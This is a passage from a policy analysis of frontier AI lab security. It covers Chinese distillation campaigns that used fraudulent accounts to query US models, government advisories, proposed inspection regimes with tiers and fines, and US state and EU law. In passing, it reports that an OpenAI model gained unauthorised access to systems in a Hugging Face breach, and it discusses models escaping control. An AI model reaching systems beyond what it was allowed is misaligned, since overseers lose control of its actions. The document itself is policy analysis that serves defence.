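In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

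Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have used this method to collect 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller models.

The limits on outgoing data that RAND proposed would do little to stop distillation. At roughly four bytes per token, 4 billion tokens come to 16 gigabytes, which could leave a lab in about ten days under RAND's monthly limit for SL5. An SL5 lab with no outside customers would be safe from distillation because distillers could not query its models.

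### The September 2026 advisory

The US government's most detailed accusation of distillation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September. According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

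The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement. Such efforts are good evidence of how badly the companies wanted the data, but they do not measure how much the data improved their models.

The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out until after mid-2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The mistake, if it is one, does not undermine the basic accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made from their own records.

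China rejected the advisory within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused the United States of double standards, since some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's reply, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), did not address the use of false accounts.

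The complaint about double standards has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American labs face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations who say the labs trained on their work illegally. Chinese officials may be a little more flexible in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitment.

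### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, though all three sources have some stake in the answer.

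Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation can replace. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI), together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one. Part of the evidence comes from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distilled models can also do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. A lab that wants strong reasoning still has to run a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

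Several other writers doubt the official American view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that training on a frontier model's answers is an efficient way to start training a new model, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judges that DeepSeek's share of the traffic Anthropic reported was too small to affect DeepSeek's next big model, while Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee, pointed to published Chinese research that American specialists recognize as genuine innovation.

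This evidence suggests that distillation greatly helps some Chinese labs, but even Just Security, which wants sanctions on the companies involved, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a model. Stopping all distillation would probably widen the American lead, but Chinese labs would keep advancing.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Zhipu could not have bought access to Mythos Preview in the ordinary way, but the September advisory accuses it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude models that were on sale. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public had preserved the lead in this skill for only about five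 months. That is close to the usual gap between American and Chinese models, which Epoch AI calculates has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four months to 14.

### Ideas that leave with people and papers

Some of that catching up needs no secret access, because once a lab shows that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power.

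Ideas also leak when researchers gossip or change jobs. These ideas flow in both directions, because rich labs hire from poorer ones and read their papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas help Chinese labs enough to overcome a tenfold shortage of compute.

According to Lohn, the Chinese government tries to draw researchers to China through inducements, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion of Chinese citizens abroad. Lohn also blames American policies that drove foreign researchers away, and recommends visas and a warmer welcome. A researcher who moves to Beijing takes years of experience along, even without stealing any files. Security rules that make foreign-born staff feel unwanted could therefore cause leaks by pushing those staff to leave.

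### Why a state-owned lab would face distillation too

If the US government took over a frontier lab and kept selling access to its models, any customer could still save the answers and train another model on them. The government would face the same fake accounts and would have to tell distillers apart from many honest customers, some of whom also send thousands of difficult questions a day.

A government that owned the labs would have some advantages in stopping distillation, because intelligence agencies may know who is behind an account when the lab does not, and the government can punish a foreign company in ways no lab can. But it can also use these powers to help private labs. The September advisory shared information about the campaigns and recommended that labs watch for suspicious patterns, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Just Security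 proposes first restricting the distilling companies' access to American technology, then imposing full financial sanctions if they persist. Prosecution is less promising for now because, according to Lohn, it is uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

A mandate could require labs to identify large customers and report suspicious use. This would make distillation slower and more expensive but wouldn't end it, because a determined company can buy access through a middleman.

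To stop distillation, a lab's owner would have to stop selling the model or sell it only to a few trusted customers. A state could do this with a lab it owned, and Anthropic did it with Mythos while remaining private. Lohn told the commission that because Mythos was not available to try, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Restricting access to prevent distillation therefore makes protecting the weights more important.

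The comparison below covers the main routes by which an AI capability can reach a rival. "Both" means that either a mandate or state ownership could prevent most leaks by that route, although neither is certain to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

| Route | Public record | What would close it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | No confirmed public case of theft | Both | The best-resourced attacks, which might still succeed |
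| Stolen code and documents | Ding's conviction | Both, in large part | Small files that an insider can memorize or photograph |
| Departing staff | Common between labs, and usually legal | Neither | Knowledge in people's heads, though secrecy duties can slow its spread |
| Distillation | Millions of exchanges, according to Anthropic and US agencies | Neither, while the lab sells public access; both, if it stops | Distillation of other companies' models |
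| Published research | Open to everyone | Both, for the lab's own papers | Papers from universities, other companies and China |
| Independent discovery | Fast imitation of o1 and AlphaFold 2 | Neither | All of it |

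## How would a mandatory security regime work?

A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the damage. It may lose customers and its lead over competitors, but a foreign state can also use the model against the rest of the country. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the country as a whole would want.

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a security measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the firm $5 billion and the whole country, including the firm, $50 billion. The measure's expected benefit is then $0.5 billion to the firm and $5 billion to the country. Buying it would leave the firm $1.5 billion worse off on average, even though the country as a whole would be $3 billion better off.

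Better information about spies would not change this firm's decision, because its calculations are already correct. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, therefore argue that lab security should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A state that owned the lab could count the full $50 billion when it set the security budget. But a law requiring the firm to buy the measure, or a subsidy of a little over $1.5 billion, would give the same protection.

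The example depends heavily on what the firm expects to lose. If a theft would cost it more than $20 billion, it would buy the measure even without a law. Opponents of regulation can therefore argue that labs already have the motive, money and skill to guard their most valuable property. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how governments and industries enforce security rules, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough against foreign states, citing the same competitive pressure that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic described. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

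The argument justifies only limited extra spending, however. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, modelled how much more a firm should spend once it counts other people's losses. They found that the increase should be at most 37 per cent of the loss that others can expect to suffer. In the example, a theft costs others $45 billion. If the chance of theft without any protection were 20 per cent, their expected loss would be $9 billion, and the extra spending should not exceed about $3.3 billion. The limit depends on assumptions about how quickly spending reduces risk, which nobody has tested on AI labs.

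### From registration to inspection

Mitch and colleagues studied American security rules for industries such as electricity, chemicals and health care, then sketched how similar rules might work for AI. The strictest regime they sketched, SAFE-AI, is hypothetical and would require an act of Congress. The regulator would be a rebuilt version of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently evaluates models with their developers' consent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills pending in December 2026 would also put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

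A developer would first register its models through a secure website, reporting how much computing each training run used, what type of model it produced and where the computing came from. The regulator would then place the developer in one of three tiers. The thresholds below are illustrative figures from Mitch and colleagues, given in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training.

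| Tier | Training compute | What the developer must achieve | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs | Baseline rules, plus standards for defending against foreign states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOPs | Baseline rules | Yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Less than 10²³ FLOPs | Registration and baseline rules | The developer certifies itself |

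GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). GPT-2 would be in Tier 3 and GPT-4 in Tier 2.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. Belfield defends the measure because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen it, but a company knows its computing budget beforehand. Belfield would have companies notify the government before a frontier training run begins, which would also give the government time to inspect the building before it holds anything worth stealing.

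The thresholds would need regular revision, though it is not obvious whether they should rise or fall. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about an eighth of that in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model in Tier 2, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to protect America's lead over China, since China would gain little from stealing a model it can already match, but less sense if the aim is to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, away from every thief.

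Developers in Tiers 1 and 2 would next look for security weaknesses, including in their staff practices and suppliers, and write a security plan for each site. The regulator would decide whether each plan was good enough. Inspectors would then visit each site, interview engineers and executives, watch how staff handle a training run or an incident, and compare what they saw with the plan. Labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and lesser ones every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would forbid retaliation.

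Some labs would also undergo penetration tests, in which authorized hackers try to break in. The testers could come from the NSA or from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. The regulator would use the results to recommend changes to the lab's plan.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that SAFE-AI's baseline rules could roughly match SL3 and that its tougher standards for Tier 1 would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. SAFE-AI therefore falls short of SL5. Congress could write SL5 into the law instead, now that a draft standard exists. The rest of the regime would work in much the same way, although inspectors would have more to check and labs would need longer to comply.

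### Fines and suspensions

A lab that failed an inspection would first get a list of problems and a deadline, for example 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. Fines would follow if it missed the deadline.

| Violation | Examples | Suggested fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documentation, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
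| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | At least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the lab fixes the problem |

Mitch and colleagues would cap a lab's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. This cap may be too low. If the firm in the invented example had annual revenue of $50 billion, it would owe at most $1 billion, which it would reach after 200 days at $5 million a day. Complying would mean a net loss of $1.5 billion, so ignoring the rule would still be cheaper unless the regulator could fine the firm again the next year. Europe's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be $2 billion for this firm and would make compliance cheaper.

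The regulator could also stop a lab from training or releasing frontier models until it fixed critical problems. For a company in a race, a few months' suspension could cost far more than any of these fines. But the government may be reluctant to suspend a lab it buys from, or to give China those months to gain ground, and the lab will know this. As another form of leverage, Belfield suggests letting only compliant companies accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires. The government could impose that condition before a lab had a model that the government would worry about losing.

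SAFE-AI would publish the names of labs that broke the rules and might describe what they did wrong. Publicity works well in industries that depend on public trust, but here it could show a foreign intelligence service where to attack. The regulator would do better to withhold the details until the lab had fixed the problem.

### Three weaker options

Mitch and colleagues also describe three arrangements that would put less pressure on the labs. Under SecureAI, federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that met security standards. FASSO would be an industry body that certified its members. In the loosest arrangement, labs would regulate themselves and the government would help those that wanted it. The grades below are the RAND team's judgements.

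| Option | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| SecureAI | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low to moderate |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

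SecureAI deserves more attention than its middling grades suggest. The White House could start it with a memorandum and a change to purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress. It would also cover the networks developers use to build models. In 2025, developers could supply models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to those networks. For models that handle secret material or inform military decisions, SecureAI would require the equivalent of SL5, which is stricter than any requirement in SAFE-AI.

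A developer could escape SecureAI by giving up government work. The hypothetical firm would accept the $2 billion measure only if federal contracts earned it more than $1.5 billion in profit. Mitch and colleagues expect this to hold standards down, because an agency that demands too much may lose access to the best models.

FASSO would have the advantage of expertise, because labs know which protections work and which merely slow people down. Labs might also take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. But FASSO's only real sanctions would be expulsion and embarrassment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that developers should advise on safety standards but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate,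 ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

In *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might secretly tamper with models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) agree that the market alone is unlikely to produce enough protection, but they prefer voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These would start at SL3 and rise to SL5 as the technology matures. Companies could choose protections to suit their risks, and government buyers would have a benchmark. A voluntary standard would be quicker to adopt than a law, but it would do nothing about the $1.5 billion gap unless a large customer insists on compliance.

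Legislators may accept only weaker measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that as of June 2026 the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

### What happened in other industries

The American electricity industry relied on voluntary rules for decades. In 1965 a power failure cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry responded by setting up a body to promote reliability. That body could not enforce its standards, and some companies did not fully follow them. The largest blackout in the grid's history came in 2003. Two years later Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which made standards mandatory and let the industry body punish companies that broke them.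 AI labs resemble electricity companies in that one careless firm can undermine everyone else's precautions.

The US government required high-risk chemical plants to meet 18 security standards, covering areas such as theft, access and computer systems. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the standards, although more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. Even while the programme was running, officials went more than ten years without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found the guidance irrelevant. A similar delay would be dangerous for AI labs. Aschenbrenner's complaint that rule-making is too slow for AI therefore applies to security rules, at least when an agency has to rewrite detailed instructions.

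Health care shows how a regulator with too few staff can struggle to enforce a law. Federal privacy rules for medical records cover more than a million providers, insurers and related organizations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, while reported incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organizations. Most organizations assessed themselves, and when officials began to audit a sample, they found that many lacked basic protections.

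An AI regulator could do much better with the same staff. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies, so 60 investigators would allow at least six for each. But the regulator would have to compete with the labs for people who understand both AI and espionage. It might also be slow to give approvals. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. A lab waiting for permission to start a training run would have even more reason to look for a way round the rules.

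Defence contracting also shows the risk of relying on self-assessment. The Pentagon originally let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some that had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

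These cases support compulsory rules, regular funding and outside inspection, but they do not show how many thefts such rules prevent. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish too little about their security performance to show which regimes protect best. Their evidence is mostly about whether firms complied with the rules, and a fully compliant firm can still lose its secrets. Nobody can therefore estimate *p*(mandate), the chance of theft from a private lab under binding rules, from the record of other industries. The RAND team also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs, so its account of what labs would find practical is less thorough than its account of the regulators.

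### Instructions or results

A regulator can tell a lab exactly what to do, or it can require a result and let the lab decide how to achieve it. Exact instructions are easier to follow and enforce. A security manager who worked under the detailed rules for classified information told the RAND team that the rules helped because they were unambiguous. Others found such rules too rigid. For example, a law that requires a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on one building would work better.

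Requiring results rather than specific methods lets companies find cheaper or newer ways to comply, but it also lets them do too little, and the regulator must then argue with each company about what counts as adequate. SAFE-AI would combine the approaches, with detailed rules for the basics and broader goals for defending against states. One goal in the RAND proposal is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or altering the weights.

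Nobody can observe whether a lab has met that goal, since a theft may go unnoticed, so in practice the inspector would judge the lab's plan rather than its results. A better standard would require a result that instruments can measure, such as a limit on how much data may leave the enclave that stores a model's weights each month. Labs could choose their own hardware, and inspectors could test whether the limit held. For newer techniques, such as confidential computing on AI chips, the regulator may have to accept broad goals for a while, because detailed instructions could commit every lab to a method that turns out not to work.

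The payment card industry's security rules are a useful compromise. They are detailed, but a company may use another method if it can show that it achieves the same purpose. For AI labs, this approach would put the burden of proof on the company that wants an exception, and the regulator would not have to foresee every new design.

### Passing an audit and stopping an attacker

An audit can make a company seem more secure than it is. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify companies under the payment card rules and found that some missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. A rulebook can also lead managers to tick off requirements and stop thinking about how an attacker might get in.

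Penetration tests address the real problem more directly. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team attacked American military networks using only publicly available tools. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the exercise exposed defences that could not cope with even fairly simple attacks, and the findings led to what eventually became US Cyber Command. The targets included the government's own networks, so state ownership does not guarantee competent security.

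Banerjee and Aarne propose similar exercises for AI companies. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Intelligence agencies would attack the companies' networks. Specialist firms would try to corrupt models on separate test systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it. The government would classify the results but share general lessons among the companies.

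A break-in test can prove that a lab is vulnerable, but not that it could resist a larger team with more time. No inspector will spend $1 billion and several years imitating an OC5 operation. The government could partly make up for this by giving its testers a head start, for example by letting them play a corrupt employee or assume that a supplier's chip contains a back door. If the testers still failed to steal the weights, that would be better evidence of security than a clean audit.

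### Can smaller firms afford it?

Security has large fixed costs. The $2 billion measure would cost a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue 4 per cent of that revenue, but a firm with $2 billion would have to spend all of it. Strict rules can therefore protect established companies from competition. Small defence contractors already complain that security rules keep them out of government work, and small medical practices have struggled to complete compulsory risk assessments because they lack the expertise.

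Belfield thinks this matters less at the frontier, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford to protect it. Only a few firms in the world can afford such runs, and each does one or two a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related argument for regulating models instead of their uses, that doing so places the burden on developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology. There is little alternative to regulating developers when the concern is theft, because the thousands of businesses that use a model never hold its weights.

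SAFE-AI, as drafted, would reach well beyond those few firms. Tier 3 has no lower limit, so it would cover even a very small general-purpose model. The model's developer would have to meet the same baseline rules as everyone else. If those rules matched SL3, a start-up would need strong protection against its own staff for a model that no intelligence service wants. Self-certification would make the rules easy to ignore, but that does not justify them. Congress could fix most of this by exempting Tier 3 and requiring no more than SL2 from Tier 2 developers unless tests revealed a dangerous ability.

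A company trying to join the leaders would face a harder problem. It would need a secure building, special hardware and an approved plan before it could train its first model above 10²⁶ operations and earn anything from it, which would deter some companies from trying. Fewer frontier labs would give spies fewer targets, but would also leave more power with the remaining companies. The regulator could keep the market open by letting newcomers rent space in data centres it had already approved. Some AI developers already work this way on cloud services that the government has cleared for federal use.

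## What security does the law already require of AI developers?

No government has enacted anything like SAFE-AI, the inspection regime the RAND team sketched. As of December 2026, no published law in the United States or the European Union expressly requires a frontier lab to protect its weights against a top state attacker. Several laws and agreements address lab security, but most let the company decide how much protection it needs.

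The American state laws mainly require developers to publish their security practices and then follow them. A lab could announce that it guards its weights against criminals but not against foreign intelligence services, and it would comply as long as it kept the promised precautions in place. Only a law that set a minimum level of security, such as SL4, would make the lab do more. Anthropic's framework, which excludes some insiders and state hackers from the threats it guards against, would violate such a law but not the state laws.

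### The executive order of June 2026

The main federal instrument is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not require labs to protect their model weights. Most of its instructions are to federal agencies, which must strengthen the government's own networks, set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry for finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

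The order also told the agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to select those partners.

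The order's only security conditions for frontier models are that this early access meet "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These should help stop a model from leaking through the government, but they don't protect the copy on the lab's own servers.

The order's section on frontier models also states that it does not authorize mandatory licences or prior approval for developing or releasing AI models. A security mandate would need neither, because the government could require a lab to guard its weights without deciding what the lab may release. The order therefore does not rule out a mandate, but Congress would probably have to create it.

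### A voluntary framework that works like a licence

On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system. Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The government has also used binding powers, for example to temporarily bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's most capable models.

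If officials can delay a release without a licensing law, they have a strong way to enforce security, because a lab loses sales every day until it fixes its defences. But release comes late in a model's life. A thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends, and a lab that uses a model only for its own research may never release it.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains rules on protecting weights, and labs cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics worry Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan told Fortune, Nolan's publication, that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". There are good reasons to keep a particular lab's defences secret, but those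 reasons do not apply to the level of security every lab must reach. RAND, for example, published its five security levels in 2024 without giving spies much help.

### The September accord

SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a non-binding accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

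By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date would be embarrassed and might annoy the administration, but it would not be fined.

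The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face breach, in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access, fits that description. None of the dated commitments mentions a spy copying weights. Some of the controls could also help against spies, but each company writes its own minimum standards. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres do much of the computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the six companies.

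### Rules for Pentagon suppliers

Congress has gone a little further for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for such AI. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon must write it into its procurement rules.

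Like the RAND team's SecureAI, this binds only labs that want to do business with the government. Congress also let the Pentagon decide how strong an attacker its suppliers should be able to resist. For labs that keep their contracts, though, this is the closest thing in federal law to a security mandate.

### California's model law

California passed the first of three similar state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

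An insider could be a disgruntled employee or an agent of Chinese intelligence, and the company decides which to prepare for. The clause also covers only model weights, so a lab does not have to say how it protects its algorithmic secrets.

California's legislators were mainly trying to collect evidence when they passed *California SB 53* (2025), whose opening findings concern transparency, public trust and incentives for good practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose them, while public bodies check the claims. A future regulator could learn from this which protections labs already use, but the law does not make a lab with weak protections improve them.

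The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a national law should go beyond requiring publication and let agencies set standards that companies must meet. It cited New York's RAISE Act as a better example, which, as then written, would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections.

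### How New York dropped its security duty

"Reasonable" is vague, but a court could have found that a lab with poor defences had broken the law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and in March 2026 the legislature repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The changes brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

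Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair. The legislature responded by requiring disclosure, but it could have replaced "reasonable" with a named security level or a list of attackers to defend against.

New York may still set a minimum security standard for AI labs. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. It is uncertain whether its new power extends to setting a minimum standard for AI labs, and a developer would probably challenge an ambitious rule in court. The final act also does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the department would have to arrange its own checks.

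### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law's wording on model weights is the same as California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the developer's own promises enforceable.

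The rules for auditors are fairly strict. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material but may have to read it on the company's premises without taking notes. A federal mandate could include the same arrangement, which lets an outsider check secret defences without creating another copy of the material for a spy to steal.

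The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. A lab that promised SL2 and delivered it would pass, even if its model needed SL5. The state's attorney general may receive only a redacted copy, and to protect its cybersecurity, the company can remove the details an inspector would most want to see.

A company can also weaken the commitments in its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is important, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

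The framework and the audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028. From January 2027, large developers need only have filed a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact, and paid a fee. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writes that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards for their weights from 1 January 2027, which is a year too early.

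### A theft that nobody has to report

The Illinois law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition has the same condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly for research, this clause would not require the lab to tell either state.

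This gap follows from the purpose of the laws. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover losing the American lead to China, the harm that most worries supporters of nationalization. A stolen model could later cause one of the harms the definition covers, but the theft itself would usually fall outside it.

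The penalties are also small. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The hypothetical firm saves $1.5 billion by not buying its security measure, which equals the maximum penalty for 500 later violations. Not buying the measure would be a violation only if the firm had promised to buy it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and defends their approach, mandatory transparency, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is persuasive for the dangers of new models, which are hard to list in advance, but less so for protecting model weights, because the necessary measures seem to change more slowly. The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft still relies on many of those that RAND recommended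 two years earlier.

### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act also applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

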